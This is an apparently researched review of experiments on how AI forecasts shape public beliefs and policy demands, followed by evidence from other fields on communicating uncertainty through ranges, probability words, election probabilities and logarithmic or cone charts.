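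The headlines reliably made existential harm seem more possible. Any effect they had on present harms was mostly to make those seem more possible too. The only sign that they distracted people from present harms is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and was not reproduced in the larger June experiment. The 95% interval for June, calculated from the reported p-value, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as the one in May is unlikely to be typical.

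These experiments are good evidence that extinction headlines don't make people dismiss present harms when someone asks about them. They are weaker evidence about attention, because a question about bias or misinformation reminds people of the subject, while a reader of real news may never get to the article about it. Newspaper space, research funding and regulators' time are also limited in a way that concern is not. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly treats Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the effects on institutions an open question.

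The University of Zurich's press release for the study, headlined *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, left out that participants rated present and existential harms about equally serious if they happened. The headline does fit the ratings of likelihood and capability, where present harms scored well above existential ones.

### Scientists and journalists as messengers

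Most people hear forecasts from intermediaries, so it would be useful to know whether a forecast's effect depends on who delivers it. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave Americans short texts about AI's effect on the environment. Half the texts described benefits, such as more efficient buildings, and half described drawbacks, such as AI's electricity use. The researchers attributed each version either to a scientist or to a news outlet reporting on scientists' findings. The final sample of 2,142 people included a control group that read nothing.

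Participants rated AI's environmental impact from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The control group averaged 8.5. The positive text raised the rating by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 20.7 when it came from a journalist. The negative text lowered it by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from a journalist. The messenger therefore mattered very little compared with the content. It made a significant difference to only one of the study's many outcomes, people's preference for a refrigerator with AI features. With so many comparisons, this result is probably due to chance.

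However, the two messengers were more alike than they seem, because the journalist was passing on scientific research and both versions therefore relied on scientists' authority. The experiment does not show how responses would differ if the same forecast came from an AI company, a campaign group or an independent institute, which have different interests in the answer. That comparison is more pressing for AI forecasts because companies are often the source.

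Agreement among experts may also influence public opinion. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about a scientific consensus increased support for AI. Forecasters can seldom use that approach honestly, because experts disagree widely about when advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

### From expectations to policy demands

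Zhang had found weak effects on policy views before. The Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019) describes three experiments in which she made people more aware of workplace automation. This did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for it. It also did not reduce their opposition to globalization, as it might have if they had started to blame machines rather than trade for lost jobs.

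An average effect near zero can hide real changes if people move in opposite directions. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific information about automation's likely effect on jobs. (Melanie Arntz had also co-written the OECD study that put 9% of jobs at high risk.) The information reduced people's concerns, but its effect on their policy demands depended on their prior beliefs about the future of work, and some groups moved in opposite directions. Menon and Zhang's null result for policy could hide a similar split, though their abstract doesn't suggest one.

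The largest experiment on policy views did find average effects. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. They showed each person one of three short speeches by an invented politician, or no speech. In the optimistic speech, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer and worse jobs, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain, and promised both to promote AI and to protect workers.

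In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation, and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on the subject. The table shows how many percentage points each speech changed these two responses and one other.

| Response | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses when explaining why | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
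| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No significant effect |

A prediction of job losses can raise demand for government action, at least when a politician makes it and promises a remedy. The effect on specific policies was less clear. Battiston and colleagues write in their discussion that the speeches did not increase demand for redistribution or for regulating large technology companies, but their results show small increases in both after every speech, although the increase for regulation was borderline. Since the optimistic speech had about the same effect as the pessimistic one, the most likely explanation is that reading anything about AI made people slightly more supportive of several policies.

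The paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", is true of the optimistic and balanced speeches, but the pessimistic speech, which was most like a warning, did not significantly change people's willingness to sign.

Battiston and colleagues also tried to measure action, which few of these studies do. At the end of the survey, participants could follow a link to the petition they had chosen on the petition website Change.org. About 43% of participants had said they would sign, but only about 3% did, although signing took only a few clicks. The researchers could not match signatures to speeches, so they could not tell whether any speech changed the number who signed. They had also added about 30 invented signatures to each petition so that participants would not worry about being identified.

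They calculate that the 3% would amount to 6.8 million American signatures if scaled up to the whole population. But their participants had just taken a paid survey about AI and had the link in front of them, so a campaign could not expect that rate from the general public.

In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, too, policy views changed less than beliefs. The negative text lowered ratings of AI's environmental impact by 29 points on average but raised support for regulating AI companies by only 5.4 points, on a scale of the same length. The positive text lowered support for regulation by 4.2 points. The researchers used one-sided tests, which count only changes in the predicted direction. With the more common two-sided tests, neither change in support would be significant at the 5% level.

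The positive text raised support for subsidizing AI-controlled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, three-quarters of its effect on beliefs. That text was about energy efficiency in buildings, so participants could easily see how the subsidy followed from what they had read, but they had to work out the case for regulation on their own.

Support for a rule can also grow while personal behavior stays the same. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, researchers told some of 993 participants that unrestricted AI tools weaken quantitative skills in the long run. Their beliefs changed by 0.43 standard deviations, enough to turn a positive average view into a negative one. Support for restricting the tools rose, but demand for them hardly changed. Parents may think a restriction would benefit everyone but not want their own child to be the only one without the tools.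 Vice President Vance had a similar worry about a unilateral pause on AI.

### How long the effects last

In most of these experiments, researchers questioned participants within minutes of showing them the message, but in one from February 2023 they waited several days. They hired American workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and built the message into a paid task in which workers read eight comments by experts and rated how positive or negative each one was. Some workers read mostly hopeful comments about AI's effects, others read mostly worrying ones, and a control group read predictions about fashion.

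Four to seven days later, a seemingly unrelated employer asked the workers about using algorithms in government decisions, and 1,502 of them answered. Those who had read hopeful comments about AI were still more supportive than the control group. The average effect was small but larger for some decisions. Hopeful comments made people 12 percentage points more likely to support using algorithms to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal construction, and worrying comments made them 8 points less likely. Neither had much effect on views about using them in parole decisions. Even workers who had started out skeptical of AI became more favorable after reading hopeful comments.

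The design has two strengths that most survey experiments lack. Workers were paid to read closely, and the later survey gave them no hint about which answers anyone wanted. Many of the 2,375 workers invited dropped out, but the findings held even when the researchers assumed that the dropouts had not changed their minds.

Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their participants again after about two months and found no remaining effect on policy preferences. If these participants were split across the experimental groups in the same proportions as the original sample, the margin of error for comparing the pessimistic speech with no speech was about five percentage points. The follow-up would probably have detected the original 6.7-point effect but could easily have missed one half as large. Two months is also much longer than a week, and Donald Trump was elected and the German government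 collapsed between the two surveys.

The kind of message may also explain some of the difference. Expert comments gave the workers reasons they might remember, such as that an algorithm can discriminate by race even without data on race. A politician's speech may work more by bringing a subject to mind, an effect that fades once people think about something else. Neither experiment tested this explanation, and no study has followed readers of an AI forecast that gives a date over time.

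### A talk at Harvard

People who read AI 2027 or listen to a long podcast get far more than a paragraph of material. The closest study of such an audience comes from a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026, which lasted about an hour. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions.

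*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports anonymous surveys taken at the start and end of a public event. Respondents estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people matched across both surveys, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

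The rise in the median makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers counted each answer as the midpoint of its range. The median of 89 answers is the 45th in order, so if 44 people had already chosen 60% or more, one more person doing so would have raised the median by 20 points. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 moved up and six moved down.

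Without a control group, it is hard to say what caused the change. Outside news probably didn't, because only an hour passed. Random guessing is also unlikely, since it would move as many people down as up. Kestin and Soares calculate that the pattern they saw was 3,734 times as probable if people tended to move upward than if they were equally likely to move either way. But a wish to agree with the speaker would also push answers upward, and anonymity only partly removes it. The event probably raised the estimates people reported, but it is unknown how much of the increase came from the arguments and how much from the occasion.

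Self-selection also limits who the result applies to. People who attend a talk with that title on a weekday evening are not typical. Their median before the event was ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. However, the Harvard question added the assumption of unimpeded development, which may have raised the answers. Fewer than half of the roughly 180 people in the room completed both surveys, so those who left early or lost interest are largely missing.

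If more people had wanted to attend than the room could hold, the organizers could have drawn lots for the seats and surveyed those who missed out. That would have shown the effect of attending on people interested in the subject, but not how the general public would react.

The most useful result may be that newcomers raised their estimates more than people who knew the subject. The mean estimate rose by 12 points among those who had heard a little about the arguments and by three among those who had heard a great deal. It fell by four among ten self-described experts, but only two of them changed their answers. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so some people may have rated their earlier knowledge lower once they had heard how much there was to know. The pattern still makes sense, because people have little reason to change their minds when they hear an argument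 they have already considered.

### Why the results differ

Longer messages may have stronger effects, and some comparisons suggest that they do. Bingaman and colleagues (2021) used single sentences about AI, with pictures. Support for AI's development was 58% in the group that read no sentence, 59% after a positive sentence and 55% after a negative one. In May 2024, other researchers used mock news articles of about 400 words in a survey of 3,165 Americans and found that the articles strongly influenced people's beliefs about AI and their support for developing it.

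But an hour-long event at Harvard moved the average estimate by about 6% of the scale, while Brodeur and colleagues' short negative text moved beliefs by about 15% of theirs. This is probably because few of their participants had thought about AI's environmental impact before, whereas the Harvard audience came because they were interested in AI risk. What people already know may matter more than the length of the message. That would also help explain Menon and Zhang's small effects, since most people already expect AI to eliminate jobs (66% did in Battiston and colleagues' control group) and would learn little from another forecast of job losses.

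A date also gives readers less to evaluate than an argument does. They can compare an explanation of why a machine could do a particular job with what they know, but if they read only that experts expect job losses by 2026, they can only decide whether to trust the experts. Anelli and colleagues (2025), whose work Battiston's group describes, went beyond explanation and showed workers videos of language models performing the main task of the workers' own occupation. The videos changed support for taxing automation and regulating AI, but not for ordinary redistribution. Nobody seems to have tested dates and arguments together by giving people the same argument with and without a date.

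Policy demands are harder to change because they depend on more than the forecast. A person can accept that AI will soon replace many workers and still oppose a basic income because of its cost, or because they distrust the government that would run it. The policy effects were largest where the message explicitly linked the forecast to a policy, as with the politicians' promises and the subsidy for efficient buildings, so that readers didn't have to make the link themselves.

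The amount of attention also varied. Battiston and colleagues' participants had to answer every question about the speech correctly before continuing, and could go back and reread it. Only 59% made no mistakes. Newspaper readers don't have to pass a test, so the same words would probably affect them less. The test is also one of the few measures of understanding in this research. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, people rated themselves as less informed about AI and the environment after reading either text, perhaps because they realized how much they had not considered. At Harvard, confidence rose along with the risk estimates. Neither result shows whether people had understood the message.

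A newer trial, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, may help separate some of these explanations. Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered a plan to show each of 1,500 people a video about technology replacing human labor, technology making workers more productive, or an unrelated economic theorem. They planned to check comprehension and record whether people opted in to training, which is closer to a decision than a stated opinion is. They scheduled the fieldwork for June 2026 and have not posted results to the trial registry.

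Nearly all of this evidence predates September 2026, when public attention to AI risk surged. The experiments of Menon and Zhang, Hoes and Gilardi, and Battiston and colleagues date from 2024, Brodeur and colleagues' from 2025, and the Harvard event from March 2026. Only 15% of the Mechanical Turk workers, who took part in early 2023, were familiar with ChatGPT. People who have since heard the main arguments many times may respond less to another forecast, as the better-informed members of the Harvard audience did. They may also respond more along party lines. Democrats and Republicans among the Mechanical Turk workers had similar views on the use of AI in government, but this may change if the parties take opposing positions.

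All of the participants were members of the public, and no experiment appears to have given officials an AI forecast and then measured what they believed or decided. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* provides the nearest evidence, from surveys of local officials in 2022 and 2023. Repeated surveys can show that officials' opinions changed, but not that a forecast changed them. Officials may respond differently from the public because they have staff to check a claim, hear from lobbyists who dispute it, and have past positions to defend.

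## Experiments on uncertainty, probabilities and growth charts from other fields

Few experiments on AI messages have varied how a forecast expresses uncertainty or how a chart shows growth. In their 2020 research agenda, Gruetzemacher and colleagues called for studies comparing ways to disseminate technology forecasts. They wanted to know how much a reader's response depends on prior exposure to the subject, the presenter's apparent intentions and the plausibility of the presentation. They also advised AI forecasters to adapt methods from climate and disaster forecasting. The specialists they consulted rated how to report forecasts to different audiences as one of the most feasible questions to study, but slightly below average in importance.

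Researchers in other fields have run many of the relevant experiments, using unemployment figures, climate reports, elections and the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Ranges, vague words and trust

Forecasters may leave out a range because they fear it will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this fear in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, which reports four online experiments with 4,249 participants. In the first, people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a central figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or read that there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

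The table combines all four experiments. It shows how much each addition changed people's ratings compared with the central figure alone, in standard deviations.

| Rating | Range beside the figure | Statement that there is "some uncertainty" |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seems | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The range slightly reduced readers' trust in the number and barely affected their trust in the people who produced it. The vague sentence reduced trust more, perhaps because it gave readers no idea how far off the number might be.

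The third experiment compared seven ways of expressing uncertainty. Adding only the word "estimated" had no effect, because readers did not notice that it signaled uncertainty. A plus-or-minus sign or a range with no central figure significantly lowered trust in the number, but a range beside the central figure did not. But only about 150 readers saw each version, and the plus-or-minus sign did no significant harm in the next experiment. The evidence that numbers work better than vague words is therefore stronger than the evidence for any one numerical format.

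The researchers also ran a trial on the live BBC News website in October 2019. Readers of an article on the labor market saw the unemployment rate given as "3.9%", "an estimated 3.9%" or "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)", and 1,531 of them answered questions about it. The range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain, by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale. It did not significantly change trust in the figure, the statisticians or the journalist.

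All of these numbers described the present or the past. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) also tested a projection in a follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*. They first repeated the comparison with 10,519 people in 12 countries, using the share of older COVID-19 patients who needed hospital care. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points out of seven and had no significant effect on trust in the source. They then showed 2,309 people in Britain either the current number of daily deaths or a projection for the following week (591, with a range of 371 to 1,081). Adding the range did not significantly lower trust in either case.

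That result is encouraging for forecasters, but the range in the second study also did not make the number seem more uncertain. Readers may have kept their trust partly because they paid little attention to the range. Kerr and colleagues also cite a contrary experiment, in which people who saw projected COVID-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than people who saw a single number.

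The results are most relevant to intervals like those around Epoch AI's compute estimates and METR's time horizons, which are often very wide. One experiment used a comparable range, an estimated fall in unemployment of between 17,000 and 215,000 (a factor of about 13), and trust held up. But when van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range in another experiment, they found no significant change in how uncertain the number seemed. A reader may accept that an AI forecast has an interval without noticing that it covers a factor of ten. The sources in these studies were also mostly official, and a wide range from an AI company or a campaign group could seem evasive.

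### What readers take "likely" to mean

Many forecasters express probability in words. The IPCC, the international climate panel, has an official scale that assigns a range of probabilities to each term. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* compares this scale with those of the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and NATO.

| Term | IPCC | EFSA | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | 66–100% | 66–90% | 60–90% |
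| Very likely (NATO: "highly likely") | 90–100% | 90–95% | More than 90% |

Psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers interpret the IPCC's probability terms as intended, and published the results as *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*. Participants read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and gave a numerical probability for each term. Their answers differed significantly from the official meanings, even when they had the IPCC's scale available. The IPCC later amended its guidelines, partly in response to this study, according to Shaping Tomorrow's World's *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part I*.

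Budescu, Por and colleagues then repeated the work in 24 countries and 17 languages in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that only 27% of about 10,000 people interpreted the terms as the IPCC meant them. The figure rose to 40% when people also received the numerical probabilities. Most readers underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones.

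Where the numbers appear matters too. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested how 924 people interpreted the probability terms that American intelligence agencies use. Some saw the official range in brackets after each term, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)". Others could click through to a table or hover over the term to see the range, and a control group got no numbers. Only the brackets helped substantially, raising agreement with the official meaning from 32% to 66%. Putting the number in the sentence therefore works much better than defining the term in an appendix or behind a link.

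Another option is to choose better ranges. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) built scales from the way people use probability terms. Readers understood these better than the official scales in both fields.

Experts also disagree about what probability words mean. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, a study of avalanche warnings in Scotland, found that 10 of 19 professional forecasters thought "likely" meant a probability of 50% or less. One took "triggering is likely" to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. A 10% probability of a rare and dangerous event can seem high enough to call the event "likely". Forecasts of AI catastrophe can cause the same confusion. A writer may call a 10% risk of extinction "likely" because it is alarming, while a reader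 takes the word to mean a probability above 50%.

This research applies fairly directly to AI forecasts because it concerns ordinary words that AI forecasters also use. When Epoch AI's researchers wrote in 2022 that high-quality training text would run out "likely before 2026", one reader could have taken that as a 55% chance and another as 90%. Epoch also uses "likely" as a confidence label for compute estimates with a wide interval, and someone who sees only the label could reasonably think the estimate is probably right.

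### Win probabilities and vote shares

An election forecaster can report the share of the vote a candidate will probably receive, or the probability that the candidate will win. The two numbers can come from the same model. If the expected vote share is m, and s is the standard deviation of the likely error, then in a two-candidate race:

P(win) = 1 − Φ((50 − m) / s)

Φ is the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a given point. With an error of 4.4 points, increasing a candidate's expected vote share from 52% to 55% raises their chance of winning from about 67% to about 87%.

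In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) tested how Americans read the two formats. They showed 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel a forecast for an invented Senate race, given as a vote share, a probability of winning, or both. The table gives the average answers for a candidate with a clear lead.

| What people saw | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they expected |
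|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the probability expected a landslide, and on average they were more certain who would win. About 9% of those who saw only the probability gave roughly that probability as the expected vote share, apparently confusing the two. Adding a margin of error to the vote share did not change people's judgments or their certainty.

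The formats were less equivalent than the researchers intended. They displayed a margin of error of two points either way, but an 87% chance of winning implies a margin of almost nine. They calculated the displayed margin from the uncertainty in the average of 20 simulated polls, but calculated the 87% from the spread between individual polls. A statistician who saw "55%, plus or minus 2" would have concluded that victory was almost certain. This weakens the comparison of how well people judged the chance of winning, but it doesn't explain why people who saw 87% expected such a large share of the vote.

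In a second study, 1,171 people played a voting game for money. Voting cost $1, and players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. When the displayed chance of winning moved 20 points away from even, voting fell by 3.4 percentage points. The researchers found no such effect for the displayed vote share. People apparently voted less when they thought the result was settled. A forecast that makes an AI catastrophe look inevitable could similarly discourage effort, but the game is weak evidence for that because a vote matters only in a close race, and work on AI safety isn't limited in that way.

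In a more recent experiment, just before the 2022 French presidential election, Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues (2025) showed 2,934 people a real forecast from *The Economist* as vote shares, as probabilities of reaching the second round, as phrases describing those probabilities, or in some combination. They report in *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations* that a control group overestimated the candidates' vote shares. Seeing the vote-share forecast lowered estimates of Emmanuel Macron's share by almost five points, making them more accurate, while seeing the probability raised them by about as much.

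Vote shares combined with probabilities were the only pairing of formats that significantly improved people's ability to name the two finalists. The French results also complicate the claim that probabilities make people too certain. Participants who saw probabilities gave a wider range of possible vote shares for the leading candidates, perhaps because a probability did little to help them estimate a vote share.

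AI forecasts involve the same choice between a quantity and the probability of an event. Ajeya Cotra gave both in her forecast for METR's time horizon, and a reader learns more from the two together than from either alone. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of being automatable, which a reader could easily take to mean that machines would do 98% of the work. Readers of a probability for "artificial general intelligence" may also each imagine a different event, whereas French voters knew what reaching the second round meant.

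### Trust after a missed forecast

A forecaster's reputation depends on events after the forecast is published. *In Dice We Trust* (Yang, Mortenson and colleagues, 2024) reports three experiments in which 498 Americans in total followed forecasts through ten simulated presidential elections. The forecast's favored candidate lost two of the ten. Each forecasting website displayed uncertainty differently, and after each election participants chose which one to consult next.

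By the last election in the first and largest experiment, 44% of participants chose a text summary, 37% chose a dot plot (in which each dot stands for an equally likely outcome) and 18% chose a chart with intervals. Participants' trust ratings for the displays differed far less than their choices did, so some of the preference may have been for convenience.

A correct forecast made people more likely to choose the same website again, by about 14 percentage points for the dot plot. The researchers tried to soften the effect of misses by showing where the actual result fell within the forecast's range of possible results, but on average this did little. This suggests that explaining after a missed date that it was only the most likely year, as the AI 2027 team had to, is unlikely to restore much trust.

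A single result is very little evidence of a forecaster's skill. Suppose one forecaster gives an AI milestone a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and another gives it 40%. If it doesn't arrive, the first gave the actual outcome a probability of 80% and the second gave it 60%, which favors the first by only four to three. Weather forecasters can check their probabilities every day, but *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), by Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood, argues that even presidential elections are too rare to show who forecasts them well.

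Some AI forecasts can be tested more often than others. Researchers can check METR's trend against each new model, and Epoch can compare its growth rates with new data every year. A forecast of when AI will surpass humans at everything may be tested only once, decades later, and a scenario may never get a clear test. The experiments with repeated elections therefore apply better to trend lines than to predicted dates for general machine intelligence.

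### Growth curves, logarithmic axes and forecast cones

People tend to underestimate exponential growth. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria had people extend rapidly growing series of numbers and graphs by intuition. It was not unusual for two-thirds of them to give less than a tenth of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help.

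This error can become large when people extrapolate an AI trend. If a model's time horizon is one hour and doubles every seven months, it will reach about 380 hours after five years. Someone who expects it to grow by an hour every seven months, as it did in the first seven months, will predict less than ten hours.

Explanations did help in a later study. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast, 2020) reports three experiments with Americans in late March 2020. Participants thought the virus's spread was closer to linear than it was. Warning them about this error raised their estimates of its growth, which in turn raised their support for social distancing. The pandemic was already affecting daily life, and people could see how the policy related to the curve. That connection is harder to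 see with most AI trends.

A logarithmic axis helps readers compare growth rates but hides absolute increases, since the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (2020), by Alessandro Romano and colleagues, reports an experiment in which about 2,000 Americans saw a graph of COVID-19 deaths with either a linear or a logarithmic axis. When asked which of two weeks had more deaths, 84% of the linear group answered correctly, compared with 41% of the logarithmic group. The logarithmic group also made less accurate predictions and had different policy preferences.

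The question about weeks is easier to answer from the linear graph because it concerns absolute numbers. A question about whether growth was speeding up might have been easier to answer from the logarithmic one. The effect of the scale on policy views is also uncertain, as Semra Sevi and colleagues found no effect on Canadians' support for confinement in an experiment the same year.

METR and Epoch AI both use logarithmic axes because the values for early models would be indistinguishable from zero on a linear axis. The pandemic results suggest that many viewers will misjudge how much larger the latest values are. Readers can also make the opposite mistake and extend a straight line indefinitely. Epidemics slow down as people become immune or change their behavior, and AI trends could slow for lack of chips, power or data, so teaching people to read an exponential curve isn't enough to help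 them predict how long it will last.

Shaded areas cause a different problem. The US National Hurricane Center publishes a cone showing where the center of a storm will probably go. The cone widens with time because the forecast becomes less certain, and the center stays inside it only about two-thirds of the time. Ian Ruginski and colleagues reported in *Non-expert interpretations of hurricane forecast uncertainty visualizations* (2016) that people who saw the cone were more likely than people who saw a set of possible tracks to think the storm would grow. Viewers can't make the same mistake about a widening band around an AI trend, because the band doesn't represent an object that could seem to grow, but they could still assume that its edges are hard limits.

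### Practices that the experiments support

The best-supported practice is to put a numerical range beside the central figure. A range gives readers more information than a vague caveat and seems to reduce trust less. For example, a sentence about METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 could read "5 hours 20 minutes (95% interval: 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes)". Readers tend not to notice how wide a range is, so it probably helps to add that the top is about four times the bottom, although none of these experiments tested such a statement.

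Forecasters who use words for probabilities should put a number in the same sentence. Budescu (2016) proposed to the IPCC that authors could also narrow the standard range when their data allow it, for example by writing "Likely (65%-75%)". AI forecasters have no common scale for these words, so their own number is more useful than a definition borrowed from another field. When a forecast gives the probability of an event, the French experiment supports giving the underlying quantity as well.

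The evidence favors stating what a growth rate adds up to by a particular date, because few readers can work this out by eye. A forecaster could also show a linear version of the chart next to the logarithmic one. Both ideas follow from the errors that researchers observed, but the experiments described here did not compare such combinations directly.

The studies give little support for relying on words such as "about" and "estimated" to convey uncertainty, or for putting definitions in an appendix. They also don't support leaving out a range to protect the forecaster's credibility. A margin of error is still worth printing for readers who know how to use it, but most of Westwood and colleagues' participants seem to have ignored the margins of error they were shown.

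Some uncertainty about AI can't be credibly quantified. Epoch's forecast of compute growth holds "absent new bottlenecks or large breakthroughs", and nobody can put a reliable interval on a breakthrough. Naming these conditions, rather than just mentioning "some uncertainty", gives readers something specific to watch for. The studies proposed by Gruetzemacher and colleagues could still test whether readers would remember the conditions, or trust the forecast less because of them.
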